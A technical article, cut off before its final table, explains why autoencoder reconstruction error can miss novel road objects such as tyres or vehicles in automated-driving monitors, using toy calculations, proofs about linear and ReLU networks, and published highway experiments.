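# Autoencoders that reconstruct novel road objects too well to flag them

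## How reconstruction error is used to flag unfamiliar road images

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an input, such as a photograph, into a set of numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Engineers working on automated driving use autoencoders to flag unfamiliar camera images, because the networks that detect lanes, cars and pedestrians can be wrong without warning on images unlike those they were trained on. An autoencoder can run alongside these networks and reconstruct every camera frame. A poor reconstruction suggests that the frame is unfamiliar, and the car can then brake or switch to a simpler, more predictable system. This method fails when the autoencoder accurately reconstructs something that was not in its training images, such as a crate on the road.

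This approach is still in use. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) lists autoencoders among the methods used in the anomaly monitor of a test car, a Volkswagen ID.3. During a trial in a German parking lot, a person lay down in the car's path. The monitor flagged the posture, which was absent from the training images, and the car made an emergency stop. After the team retrained the perception model on the recorded scene, the monitor classified the same situation as known. The trial was a staged demonstration of one situation, with no count of misses or false alarms, so it does not show how often such a monitor would overlook something.

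### The network and its training

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the image into the code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. For pictures, both usually consist of convolutional layers. *Stacked Convolutional Auto-Encoders for Hierarchical Feature Extraction* (Masci, Meier and colleagues, 2011) described this design early on. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter responds strongly wherever its pattern occurs, such as a vertical edge, and the grid of its responses is called a feature map.

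*Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images* (Mosin, Staron and colleagues, 2022) describes a typical autoencoder. Its input is a highway image of 320 by 192 pixels. The encoder has three convolutional layers, each with a pooling step that halves the width and height, first to 160 by 96, then 80 by 48, then 40 by 24. Another convolutional layer, the bottleneck, produces 512 feature maps of 40 by 24. The decoder has three layers that each double the width and height, followed by a final layer that outputs pixel values between 0 and 1. The network also has skip connections, which carry encoder activations directly to the decoder, bypassing the bottleneck.

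The word "bottleneck" can mislead here, because the middle of this network has room for more numbers than the image itself. A colour image of 320 by 192 pixels contains 184,320 numbers, while 512 maps of 40 by 24 contain 491,520. Other autoencoders do compress their input. Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, compresses handwritten digits of 784 pixels into 16 numbers and reconstructs them legibly, but with only 8 numbers, a 4 is reconstructed as a 9.

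Training needs a measure of how far the output is from the input. The usual choice is the mean squared error. If an image x consists of K pixel values x₁, …, x_K, and the network's output consists of the values x̂₁, …, x̂_K, the reconstruction error is

E(x) = (1/K) · Σₖ (xₖ − x̂ₖ)²

The training algorithm passes the images through the network repeatedly, each time adjusting the weights slightly to lower the average of E over the training set. Mosin and colleagues ran 1,000 such passes over 256 simulated images of empty highway. They used only normal images, which is standard practice. This is much of the method's appeal, because each image serves as its own target output, so nobody has to label images or photograph rare and dangerous situations.

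*Are generative deep models for novelty detection truly better?* (Škvára, Pevný and Šmídl, 2018) defines the novelty score of a new sample as the same reconstruction error that training minimised, computed with the learned weights held fixed.

### Turning the error into an alarm

A detector flags an image as unfamiliar when the autoencoder's reconstruction error exceeds a threshold. The best-known method in robotics comes from Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*. Their robot steered by a neural network in familiar types of surroundings, where it drove 50% faster than a cautious baseline policy allowed, and fell back on the cautious policy when the error marked the view as novel. According to Chen, Yoon and Shao (2019), in *Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning*, Richter and Roy trained the autoencoder on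 the same hallway images as the steering network and set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the mean squared errors for those images.

*Autoencoder-based Semantic Novelty Detection* (Rausch, Motamedi Sedeh and Zhang, 2021) reports that earlier work by Japkowicz and colleagues based the threshold on the largest reconstruction error of any training example. One odd training image could therefore raise the threshold for every other image. A threshold based on a percentile of the training errors is less sensitive to such outliers.

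A threshold at the 99th percentile of reconstruction error on the training images will flag about one ordinary frame in a hundred, and probably more, since the network reconstructs its training images better than new ones. At 30 frames a second, that is a false alarm about every three seconds, unless the system requires several high scores in a row. *Enhancing Rover Mobility Monitoring* (2024), which applies an autoencoder to data from the Mars rover Curiosity, uses the 99.9th percentile to limit the number of samples that need a close look, and notes that a lower percentile would catch a broader range of anomalies.

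What the percentile cannot do is say anything about misses. Its calculation involves no novel image at all.

A toy case shows both outcomes. Suppose each image is a strip of four grey pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and ordinary road has a value near 0.40. An engineer trains an autoencoder on 200 strips of road, some with dark shadows, and sets the threshold at 0.0010 because 198 of the 200 reconstruction errors are at or below it. The engineer then tests two new strips, in which the middle two pixels are covered by a pale crate and a black tyre respectively.

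| | Pale crate | Black tyre |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.40, 0.70, 0.70, 0.40 | 0.40, 0.10, 0.10, 0.40 |
| Output | 0.41, 0.48, 0.50, 0.42 | 0.41, 0.13, 0.12, 0.39 |
| Squared differences | 0.0001, 0.0484, 0.0400, 0.0004 | 0.0001, 0.0009, 0.0004, 0.0001 |
| Mean squared error | 0.0222 | 0.0004 |
| Against the threshold of 0.0010 | above: detection | below: miss |

The crate and the tyre are both new to the network, and both differ from the road by 0.30. The network reconstructs the crate as closer to road grey than it is, and the resulting error reveals the crate as unfamiliar. It reconstructs the tyre almost perfectly, perhaps because it had already learned to draw dark patches from shadows, so the tyre's error is about as low as plain asphalt's.

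### What the method takes for granted

Using reconstruction error to flag unfamiliar road images assumes that the network reconstructs unfamiliar content worse than familiar content. *Towards Anomaly Detection in Dashcam Videos* (2020) states that an autoencoder trained on normal driving clips should reconstruct normal scenes accurately and fail on anomalous ones, because the distribution of the data has changed. Škvára and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the network "will likely not produce a good reconstruction" of an anomaly because it had no similar samples to learn from.

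Nothing in training forces an autoencoder to reconstruct unfamiliar objects badly. The training objective is an average over normal images, and no term in it rewards poor reconstruction of crates, tyres or anything else. Michelucci shows that the mean squared error is lowest when the output equals the input, so a network that copied every possible image would get a perfect training score but could not flag anything. Designers rely on the bottleneck or another restriction to prevent this, and hope that the remaining capacity is specific to roads. In *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, Bouman and Heskes (2025) say that the assumption that unfamiliar inputs will be reconstructed badly does not hold, and prove that simple autoencoders can have zero error on inputs arbitrarily far from all the training data.

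A frame with a new object in it can also score low because the error is averaged over the whole frame. Suppose the crate from the table covers 20 by 20 pixels of a 320 by 192 grey frame, and the network reconstructs it as badly as before. The crate makes up only 400 of the 61,440 pixels, so the average error, including the road's small errors, is about 0.0005. That is half the threshold, so the frame isn't flagged. A pixel-by-pixel error map would still show a bright square where the crate is, and scoring small regions separately would detect it. The tyre's part of the map, however, is nearly as dark as the road around it, so no way of pooling the pixel errors would reveal it. This is unwanted reconstruction, and fixing it requires changing the network, its training or the measure of difference.

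### A new scene and a new object

A road image can be unfamiliar in two ways. The whole scene may change, as when night falls, fog comes down or the highway gives way to a city street, or a new object may appear in an otherwise unchanged scene. Mosin and colleagues call the first a context anomaly and the second a semantic anomaly. A context anomaly alters a large part of the image, often the whole background, so overall colour and texture are enough to detect it. A semantic anomaly occupies a small part of the image, so the evidence for it is local.

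An unfamiliar object is harder to flag by reconstruction error than a change such as fog. Fog alters nearly every pixel, so small errors add up across the image, whereas a crate alters only a few. The crate's edges, corners and flat grey surfaces also occur in guard rails, road signs and lane markings, which the network has learned to reconstruct. *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Bogdoll, Nitsche and Zöllner, 2022) likewise ranks object-level anomalies as harder to detect than shifts of the whole domain. It also describes an autoencoder built for such shifts, which compares the distribution of reconstruction quality over a batch of images with the distribution on the training data. This suits a change of city or weather, which lasts for many frames, but a crate that appears in only a handful would barely change the distribution.

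Much of the early encouraging evidence came from tests involving changes of scene. Richter and Roy's robot had to notice that it had entered a different kind of environment. According to Chen and colleagues, Richter and Roy cautioned that their hallways were highly structured and that a pixel-wise error would not work well on more varied images, such as those from real driving. Chen and colleagues tested a switch between real streets and an indoor track for model cars. Kratz (2019), in *Novel Scenario Detection in Road Traffic Images*, compared three detectors based on convolutional autoencoders on simulated and real road images, but Mosin and colleagues point out that this study, too, considered only context anomalies.

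An experiment by Rausch and colleagues shows that success of that kind guarantees little. Richter and Roy had also tested their detector on handwritten digits, with letters in unusual fonts as the novel class. Rausch and colleagues repeated this test with the 99th-percentile threshold, and the detector flagged all 100 letters and none of the 100 digits. When they removed the digits 2, 3 and 5 from the training set and presented those as novel, the detector missed 83% of them. A 3 consists of the same strokes as an 8 or a 9, on the same black background, and the network could evidently reconstruct it without having been trained on one. Digits are very different from traffic, but an unknown vehicle on a known road is more like the missing 3 than like the letters.

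### Scoring the alarm

Evaluating a detector takes a test set in which someone has marked the novel images. The true positive rate is the share of novel images that the alarm flags, and the false positive rate is the share of normal images that it flags by mistake:

TPR = TP / (TP + FN)  and  FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

TP and FN are the numbers of novel images with reconstruction errors above and below the threshold, and FP and TN are the same counts for normal images. Raising the threshold lowers both the true positive rate and the false positive rate, sometimes by very different amounts. Mosin and colleagues tested simulated highway images, treating empty road as normal and any vehicle as novel. They could catch all 31 vehicle images only with a threshold that also flagged 61% of the 100 empty ones. A slightly higher threshold missed one vehicle image, lowering the true positive rate to 97%,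 but reduced the false positive rate to 5%.

Researchers mostly compare detectors by AUROC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a random novel example scores higher than a random normal one. A perfect detector scores 1 and chance gives 0.5, while a value below 0.5 means that the network tends to rebuild novel images better than normal ones. In the toy case, the crate and the tyre had errors of 0.0222 and 0.0004. If four ordinary strips have errors of 0.0002, 0.0003, 0.0005 and 0.0009, the crate scores higher than all four and the tyre scores higher than two. The novel object therefore scores higher in six of the eight pairings, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. A detector with a high AUROC can still produce many false positives at a particular threshold, and the one with the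 61% false positive rate had an AUROC of 0.976.

Average precision is stricter when novelty is rare. Precision is the share of flagged images that are novel, TP / (TP + FP), and average precision summarises it over all thresholds as the area under the precision-recall curve (recall is another name for the true positive rate). It can be computed by ranking the images by score and averaging the precision at the rank of each novel image. In the toy case, the crate comes first, with a precision of 1, and the tyre fourth, with a precision of 2/4, so the average precision is 0.75, the same as the AUROC. If the four ordinary strips are replaced with 400, a hundred at each of the four error values, the AUROC is still 0.75. But 200 ordinary strips now rank above the tyre, so the precision at its rank drops to about 0.01 and the average precision falls to 0.50. On a real road, almost every frame is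 ordinary, and so is almost every pixel within a frame, so the same AUROC can correspond to very different numbers of false alarms per object found.

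## Why an autoencoder can rebuild what it has never seen

The black tyre in the toy example escaped detection because the network could reconstruct it, although no training strip contained a tyre. For the simplest kind of autoencoder, a short calculation gives every input that the network reconstructs without error, and most of these inputs lie far from the training data. There is no such exact calculation for deep networks, but small experiments show that they can also reconstruct inputs far from their training data. Convolution is a further cause.

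### The linear case

A linear autoencoder has one encoding layer and one decoding layer, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. If an image is a row x of n pixel values, the encoder turns x into a code of d numbers, with d smaller than n, and the decoder turns the code back into n pixel values. Bouman and Heskes start from a late-1980s result that this network, at its lowest training error, does the same job as principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the d directions along which the data vary most. The encoder measures how far the image extends along each of these directions, and the decoder adds the directions back together in the measured amounts, so any part of the image that points in another direction is lost.

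These directions span a flat subspace, such as a line or a plane, and the output is the point of the subspace closest to the input. Write the directions as the columns of a matrix V, each of length 1 and at right angles to the others, so that VᵀV is the identity matrix. Leaving aside the average image, which the method first subtracts, the output is

x̂ = x V Vᵀ

Now take any point a in the subspace. It is a combination of the directions, a = cVᵀ, where c is a row of d numbers. Its reconstruction is

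â = a V Vᵀ = c (VᵀV) Vᵀ = c Vᵀ = a

The error is zero for any numbers in c, however large. Moving away from one training point could mean moving towards another, so Bouman and Heskes start at the outer edge of the data, as projected onto the subspace, and move outwards. This takes the point away from all the training data at once. Their proof also covers networks that add a constant, or bias, in each layer. The bias only shifts the subspace so that it passes through the average training image.

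Suppose the normal points are (t, t), with t between 0 and 1, and the code is a single number. The subspace is then the diagonal line, and the network replaces both coordinates with their average. It reconstructs (100, 100) with zero error, although the nearest normal point, (1, 1), is 140 units away. It reconstructs (0.5, 0.7), which is only 0.14 from the nearest normal point, as (0.6, 0.6), with a squared error of 0.02. A detector would flag the second point and pass the first, which is about a thousand times as far from the normal points, because the error depends only on the distance from the line.

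A linear autoencoder can reconstruct pixel values outside the range it was trained on. Suppose one with a one-number code is trained on strips of smooth asphalt, each with four equal pixels between 0.3 and 0.5. Its output is the average of the four input pixels, repeated four times. It therefore reconstructs the side of a white van, with four pixels of 0.95, perfectly. It reconstructs a strip of slightly rough asphalt, with pixels of 0.38, 0.42, 0.39 and 0.41, as four pixels of 0.40. That gives a mean squared error of 0.00025, so the road gets a higher anomaly score than the van.

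Deep networks can also reconstruct plain surfaces they were not trained on. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, trained a convolutional autoencoder on small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on uniformly grey images. The AUROC was 0.006, which means a grey image almost never had a higher reconstruction error than an ordinary photograph.

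### Beyond the data and between its clusters

Practical autoencoders put a nonlinear function between their layers. The most common one, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. Each input makes some units positive and sets the others to zero. As long as that pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies the input by fixed numbers and adds constants, so a ReLU network consists of many linear pieces joined at their edges. On a straight path away from the training data, the pattern eventually stops changing and the last linear piece continues indefinitely. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that two-layer ReLU networks quickly approach linear behaviour in every direction from the origin, and gives examples in which this happens almost as soon as the input leaves the training range.

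The diagonal example also works in a small ReLU network. Bouman and Heskes choose a bias that keeps the coding unit positive for all the training points. The unit is also positive for (100, 100), so the ReLU changes nothing and the network still reconstructs the point exactly. *Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) gives a simpler case. Without bias terms, an all-black image produces an all-black output because zero times any weight is zero, so the error is zero no matter what the training images were.

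Far from the data, linear behaviour gives a good reconstruction only if the encoder and decoder also undo each other, and no training example pushes them to do so there. Bouman and Heskes tested this using a small ReLU network with a one-number code and 100 points from a round two-dimensional cloud. Well outside the cloud, they found an area where reconstruction was nearly perfect, with lower errors than in much of the cloud itself. In the opposite direction, the encoder and decoder no longer matched perfectly, but some errors were still low enough for anomalies to be missed. When the points were scattered around a parabola, the areas of near-perfect reconstruction were larger.

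How well an autoencoder reconstructs inputs outside its training data also depends on its activation function. In the same experiments, a network using the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that flattens out at both ends, stopped reconstructing well at about the point where the data ended. Image autoencoders often combine ReLUs with a final sigmoid that keeps pixel values between 0 and 1, which reduces the problem without removing it. A smooth activation function is not enough to prevent the problem. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) measured a network built from GELUs, a smoothed relative of the ReLU, and found that the network's output grew without limit on both sides, even though a single GELU unit levels off on one side.

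New objects can also fall between groups of familiar ones. Yoon and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a one-number code on two separate clusters of points in a plane. Because the decoder is continuous, its output traces an unbroken curve across the gap as the code moves from one cluster's values to the other's. Points near this curve had low errors, in some cases lower than those of points inside the clusters. Bouman and Heskes found a band of low error between two clusters even in sigmoid networks. If the training images of a road contain cars and lorries, a trailer of in-between size and shape could fall into such a gap.

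An autoencoder also needs to fill gaps to be useful, since it must reconstruct normal road that it has not seen before. *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) describes the ideal as an error that rises wherever the training data become less dense, but ordinary training has no loss term to encourage this.

### Searching for images that escape

Bouman and Heskes then looked for such failures in a convolutional autoencoder for images. They trained it on the digits 4, 5 and 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and limited its code to two numbers so that they could plot every code on a flat map. They decoded each point of a grid on this map into an artificial image, passed that image through the whole autoencoder, and recorded its reconstruction error. They also plotted the codes of the training digits on the map and looked for places with a very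 low error but no training digits nearby.

One such place was at (−4.2, −5.2). The decoder turned this code into a shape that shared features with the training digits but did not resemble any of them. Its error was 0.014, while the lowest error of any training image was 8.47. Any threshold low enough to flag this shape would also flag the entire training set. A second network, trained on the digits 0 and 1, produced a blend of the two at a similar spot where the classes met. The blend had an error of 0.022, while the lowest training error was 1.61.

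The units of these errors are unclear. They are probably sums over the 784 pixels of each image, because pixel values ran from 0 to 1 and a mean squared error per pixel could not exceed 1. If both figures use the same scale, the error for the first shape was about 1/600 of the error for the best training digit.

This search is biased towards finding low errors, because every candidate is an image the decoder has just produced. The error is low whenever the encoder maps that image back to roughly the code it came from, an advantage that a photograph of a real object doesn't have. Many different images also share each code, as Bouman and Heskes point out, so a low error at a point on the map does not mean that the autoencoder would accurately reconstruct a real image with the same code.

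A grid search is practical only for very short codes. At 100 steps per number, a code of two numbers takes 10,000 decodings, but a code of 16 would take 10³². For longer codes, Bouman and Heskes propose projected gradient descent, which other researchers use to find inputs that fool classifiers. The search would decode a starting code and measure the reconstruction error of the resulting image. It would then calculate how small changes to each number in the code would affect the error, and move the code a short step in the direction that lowers it. If that step left an allowed region, the search would move the code to the nearest allowed point before continuing.

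Bouman and Heskes did not try this, but Yoon and colleagues had already used a related search, which added random noise at every step, in a new training method. When they ran the search on an autoencoder given only ordinary training, it led to images that did not look like digits.

The allowed region would be important for a road autoencoder, because without one the search could return empty asphalt, which should have a low error. Someone would also have to look at the results. In the network trained on 0 and 1, Bouman and Heskes found another area with a low error and few training digits, but its images were 1s drawn at an unusual slant, which any user of the detector would want to pass as normal.

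### Familiar parts in an unfamiliar whole

A convolutional autoencoder can also reconstruct something new in a more ordinary way, without relying on strange points far from the data. Each number in its code depends on a limited area of the image, and the network applies the same filters everywhere. In the highway autoencoder of Mosin and colleagues, each position in the code corresponds to a block of 8 by 8 pixels, plus some surroundings, and holds more numbers than the block. The network doesn't have to represent a highway as a whole, because it can get a low training error by learning to encode and redraw small blocks.

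The 256 training images of empty highway, with 960 blocks each, amount to about 246,000 example blocks. They include smooth grey surfaces, bright paint against dark asphalt, straight edges at many angles, shadows and foliage. A vehicle has flat panels, straight edges, dark windows and a shadow underneath. If the network can redraw each block of the vehicle, it can redraw the whole vehicle. The reconstruction error doesn't measure whether the blocks belong together.

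Yoon and colleagues tested this idea by training an autoencoder on complete MNIST digits and making two sets of false ones. They made the first by blacking out the upper or lower half of a digit, and the second by joining the top of one digit to the bottom of another. The table gives the AUROC for these images and several others, including some results for the autoencoder trained on colour photographs.

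| Training images | Test images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Random noise | 1.00 |
| Handwritten digits | Characters from many alphabets | 0.885 |
| Handwritten digits | Halves of two different digits, joined | 0.761 |
| Handwritten digits | Digits with one half blacked out | 0.523 |
| Colour photographs | Random noise | 1.00 |
| Colour photographs | Faces | 0.655 |
| Colour photographs | House numbers | 0.175 |

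The reconstruction error barely distinguished half-digits from whole ones, perhaps partly because half a digit has only half the ink, so there is less to reconstruct wrongly. The joined digits, which aren't missing any ink, were easier to detect, with an AUROC of 0.761, though detection was still far from reliable. When Yoon and colleagues left one digit out of the training set and used it as the novel class, the AUROC was 0.537 for the 9 and 0.542 for the 7. They suggest that the network assembled the missing digit from parts of the others, since a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9. The 3 that Rausch and colleagues' detector missed is consistent with this explanation.

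If this is right, an autoencoder trained on more complex shapes should miss more novel inputs. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (Denouden, Salay and colleagues, 2018) reports results consistent with this. They trained a separate autoencoder on each digit and treated the other nine as novel. The best network trained on 1s had an AUROC of 0.999, but the best one trained on 8s reached only 0.778. A 1 is little more than a straight stroke, whereas an 8 contains curves and crossings that also occur in other digits. Road images are far more complex than either, so an autoencoder that reconstructs them well has probably learned many reusable parts.

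In *Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know*, Havtorn, Frellsen and colleagues (2021) looked for these shared parts inside the network. They used variational autoencoders, in which the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes. Their networks stacked several codes, from fine detail up to general content. A network trained on small pictures of clothing reconstructed handwritten digits about as well as clothing. They then trained a second network on digits, fed the same images to both and compared the internal features. Features from the early layers correlated strongly between the two networks, while those from later layers correlated less.

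They also replaced the codes for fine detail with values the network predicted from the more general codes above them. As they replaced more codes, the reconstructions of digits looked more and more like clothing. In a similar network trained on faces, a pair of sunglasses first became ordinary glasses and then vanished. The unfamiliar content had evidently passed through the codes for fine detail. These networks had skip connections between their codes, so the result applies less directly to an autoencoder with a single narrow bottleneck. It does fit the highway network, whose bottleneck keeps a separate, large code for every small block.

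### Copying and weak signals

Another explanation is that the network has learned to copy. An identity shortcut is a solution in which the output nearly equals the input, whatever the input is. You, Cui and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Model for Multi-class Anomaly Detection*, show how it can arise in a single layer with the output

y = xw + b

A fully connected layer computes y = wx + b, where x is the input, w is a matrix of weights and b is a bias. Training pushes y towards x, and the error falls to zero when w is the identity matrix and b is zero. The layer then copies novel inputs as faithfully as normal ones. A convolutional layer can do the same if one weight in each filter passes the central pixel through and the rest are zero. You et al. observed this copying in networks that reconstruct features instead of pixels, where detection got worse late in training while the training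 error kept falling.

Convolution makes copying easy to learn. When a single filter of 5 by 5 weights is trained to reproduce a grey image, each position in the image gives one equation, because the weighted sum of the 25 pixels must equal the central pixel. If the image contains 25 linearly independent patches, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, the only solution is a weight of 1 at the centre and 0 elsewhere. That filter copies any image. *Identity Crisis* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2019) proves a general version of this for one-layer networks, so a single training image can be enough for a network to learn to copy.

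Convolutional networks of up to five layers, trained on one picture of a 7, learned to copy digits, clothing and abstract patterns fairly accurately. A 20-layer network trained on the same picture produced the 7 whatever image it received. But after training on 60,000 digits, a 20-layer network copied other kinds of images reasonably well too. When a fully connected network, in which every unit receives the whole image, was trained on the same 60,000 digits, it did not learn to copy images unlike digits.

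Zhang and colleagues' networks had no bottleneck, and a severe bottleneck can reverse their result. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2018) reports on convolutional autoencoders that shrink the image drastically before rebuilding it. After training on two small photographs, one of these networks could output only combinations of the two. A network like this would reconstruct a novel object very badly, but it would also reconstruct an unseen stretch of road very badly.

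Researchers disagree about whether varied training data cause copying. *BoRAD* (2026) argues that when one network has to cover many classes of objects, the patterns specific to each class become harder to learn, which makes the network more likely to copy its input instead. *Toward Multi-class Anomaly Detection* (2024) reports that a plain autoencoder copied its input on a toy dataset even with a single class, and attributes the problem to the model. The two views are compatible if varied data encourage copying only when the architecture permits it. Road images are varied, and an autoencoder can copy them if its code contains more numbers than the image does.

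The identity shortcut cannot explain every case of unwanted reconstruction. A code of two numbers cannot hold a copy of an arbitrary image, yet Bouman and Heskes found non-digits that their autoencoder reconstructed well with such a code. They chose that size because Cai and colleagues had shown that a small enough code avoids the shortcut. Yoon and colleagues' digit autoencoder could not reconstruct a picture of a shirt, so it was not a general copier, but it did reconstruct fragments of digits. Testing a network on random noise or a picture from an unrelated collection helps to tell whether it copies its input or assembles familiar parts. A network that copies returns either input recognisably, while one that assembles familiar parts distorts whatever those parts cannot form.

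Zhou offers a different explanation, in which a novel input gets a low error because the numbers that represent it are small. Within one linear piece of a ReLU network, the output has the form Γx + B, where Γ is a matrix and B a constant. The size of the error then has an upper limit:

‖x − x̂‖ ≤ ‖I − Γ‖ · ‖x‖ + ‖B‖

The bars stand for the length of a vector or the size of a matrix. A smaller x lowers this limit, whether or not the network has learned anything about x. Zhou's autoencoder reconstructs the features that an image classifier computes, and classifiers tend to produce smaller features for unfamiliar images. In one comparison, ordinary photographs were the normal class and cropped pictures of scenes were the novel one. Switching from reconstructing images to reconstructing features lowered the AUROC from 0.700 to 0.075. Dividing the error by the length of the feature vector raised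 it to 0.981, which is good evidence that small features had caused the drop.

Bouman and Heskes list this among the general explanations for unwanted reconstruction, but Zhou's evidence concerns features. In a camera image, an unknown object has smaller pixel values than the road only if it is dark. For dark objects, a similar effect is at least plausible. Suppose a network returns every pixel 10% too dark. A white pixel of 0.90 becomes 0.81, with a squared error of 0.0081, while a nearly black pixel of 0.10 becomes 0.09, with a squared error of 0.0001. The relative error is the same, but the dark pixel adds only 1/81 as much to the score. This would make a tyre or a piece of dark debris harder to detect than a white box.

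### From possible misses to likely ones

The subspace proof shows that some badly missed points exist, but not that real objects are among them. In a space of many pixels, a flat subspace of much lower dimension takes up no volume, so an image chosen at random will almost certainly lie outside it. A linear autoencoder that keeps 16 of 784 directions loses on average about 98% of the squared size of random noise, which agrees with the perfect scores for noise in Yoon and colleagues' tests.

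Real objects, unlike random images, have surfaces, edges and shading like those on the road, so their images are much closer to what the decoder can produce. The shared-parts explanation therefore probably matters more for road cameras than the existence of zero-error points far from the training data. But the direct evidence for it comes mostly from images of digits and clothing on black backgrounds, where parts are easy to separate and recombine.

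Even on handwritten digits, an autoencoder can perform well on average and still miss a few novel images badly. Denouden and colleagues trained an autoencoder with a code of 16 numbers on 0s and found images of other digits that it reconstructed with lower error than at least 48% of the test 0s. A threshold low enough to catch these would also flag about half of the normal images. Yet a network with this code size had an AUROC of 0.979 on the same task. Mosin and colleagues' highway detector scored vehicle images above empty road in nearly every pairing, even though its architecture had ample capacity to copy its input. A detector can also have a high AUROC while always missing one class of objects.

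The failures are also unstable. Bouman and Heskes tried several combinations of digits and found that the problem appeared in only some networks, depending on which digits counted as normal and on the random seed, which fixes the network's starting weights. In some runs, areas of low error disappeared after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. Nobody can predict these changes from the training error. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) still describes the causes of failure, and the conditions under which autoencoders are reliable, as "insufficiently understood". If road networks behave like these digit networks, a detector that flags a crate today could miss the same crate after retraining, even with the same architecture and images. A test on novel objects would then apply only to the tested weights.

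## What has been measured on road images

Most published tests of autoencoders on road images involve a change of weather, daylight or landscape, and only a few involve new objects. The most detailed tests with new objects are by Mosin and colleagues at Volvo Cars, Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg. They used ordinary vehicles on an otherwise empty highway to represent objects missing from a real system's training data.

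### Vehicles on an empty highway

The experiments began with real photographs from KITTI, a set of driving images recorded in Karlsruhe, Germany. Only 354 of its images resembled a highway. The network trained on 266 images of empty road, and the test set had 57 more empty images and 31 with vehicles. The AUROC was 0.613. For a test set this small, a standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.49 to 0.74, so the detector may have done no better than chance.

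The reconstructions suggest two reasons for the low score. The network reconstructed an image with a silver car in much the same way as an image of empty road, which is unwanted reconstruction. It also made errors at the edges of tree crowns, a normal part of the scene. These errors raise the anomaly scores of ordinary images and can hide a vehicle even when the network reconstructs the vehicle badly. The network reconstructed a red car differently from the silver one, so the researchers suspected that colour mattered.

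To test this, the researchers switched to simulated images, where they could change one thing at a time. The AUROC of 0.976 mentioned earlier came from images made with the simulator Pro-SiVIC, in which most of the vehicles were yellow. The researchers recoloured the yellow vehicles grey and ran the same trained network again. They then converted all the images to greyscale and trained a new network on them.

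They also scored each image using the code instead of the output. They averaged each of the 512 feature maps in the bottleneck to a single number and fitted a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the normal codes. The table gives the AUROC for both scores and the false positive rate at the highest threshold that still flags all 31 vehicle images.

| Test images | AUROC, reconstruction error | False positive rate, reconstruction error | AUROC, code | False positive rate, code |
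|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original colours | 0.976 | 61% | 0.954 | 13% |
| Yellow vehicles made grey | 0.947 | 52% | 0.954 | 14% |
| Everything in greyscale | 0.727 | 82% | 0.871 | 65% |

A summary table in the same paper lists the two lower AUROCs of the reconstruction error as 0.965 and 0.703, which doesn't change the order.

These false positive rates are the share of normal images that were flagged, although the paper mistakenly describes them as the share of alarms that are false. In the first row, the detector flagged 61 of the 100 empty images and all 31 vehicle images, so 61 of 92 alarms, or 66%, were false.

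Colour can strongly affect the reconstruction error. An image of a yellow car had the highest error of all the vehicle images, 0.2457 on a normalised scale, but scored only 0.1007 when the car was recoloured grey. Nothing else in the picture had changed, so colour accounted for nearly 60% of the original score. In greyscale, the car was hardly visible in the error map. The score based on the bottleneck code fell only from 0.1713 to 0.1662, so the code still contained evidence of the car that was mostly missing from the pixel error.

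These results fit the shared-parts explanation. Under that explanation, yellow paint was the one part the network had not learned to redraw from images of empty highway. The recolouring test is the stronger evidence because it used the same network throughout. The drop in greyscale could be partly due to chance differences between two training runs.

Recolouring did not make every result worse, however. The false positive rate at full detection fell from 61% to 52% when the yellow vehicles were turned grey. This rate depends entirely on the vehicle image with the lowest error. The network and the 100 empty images were the same in both tests, so the lowest vehicle error must have risen. The drop amounts to nine empty images, and a rate that depends on one vehicle image can easily shift by that much.

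### When skip connections help

Skip connections should make unwanted reconstruction worse, since they carry fine detail around the bottleneck. Mosin and colleagues found a case of the opposite in images from CARLA, an open-source driving simulator with more realistic light, reflections and shadows. They trained on 389 images of empty highway and tested on 48 empty images and 50 with cars, motorcyclists or cyclists. A large network had an AUROC of 0.332 without skip connections and 0.993 with them. With skip connections, a threshold that caught all 50 novel images flagged only four of the 48 empty ones.

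The researchers' explanation is that the network with skip connections learned to reconstruct normal images better. Its error on normal images held out for validation was also closer to its error on the training images. This can improve detection even if the network also gets better at reconstructing vehicles, because the AUROC depends on how the scores for normal images and images with vehicles overlap.

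Suppose, with invented numbers, that a network without skip connections has errors between 0.010 and 0.020 on empty road, depending on how much foliage is in view, and that a car adds 0.002. Foliage can change the error by much more than the car does, and if the errors are spread evenly over that range, the AUROC is 0.68. Now suppose that skip connections reduce the errors on empty road to between 0.0010 and 0.0014, and the car's contribution to 0.0010. The network reconstructs the car twice as well as before, but every image with a car now has a higher error than every empty one, so the AUROC is 1.

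The error maps suggest that the network still reconstructed much of the novel objects, but that background errors had become small enough for the remaining errors on the objects to stand out. In an image with a grey car and a cyclist, the largest errors were at the cyclist and the car's rear light, so the network had apparently reconstructed most of the grey bodywork. A red car again showed up more clearly than a grey one.

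The large network without skip connections may have scored below chance because a vehicle hides part of the scene. If the network redraws a smooth door panel more accurately than the leaves or lane markings behind it, the vehicle lowers the total error. Better background reconstruction doesn't explain the below-chance score.

Skip connections also did not consistently help. The next table shows the AUROC of the reconstruction error for a small network (3 million weights) and a large one (22 million weights) after 50 and 1,000 passes through the training images.

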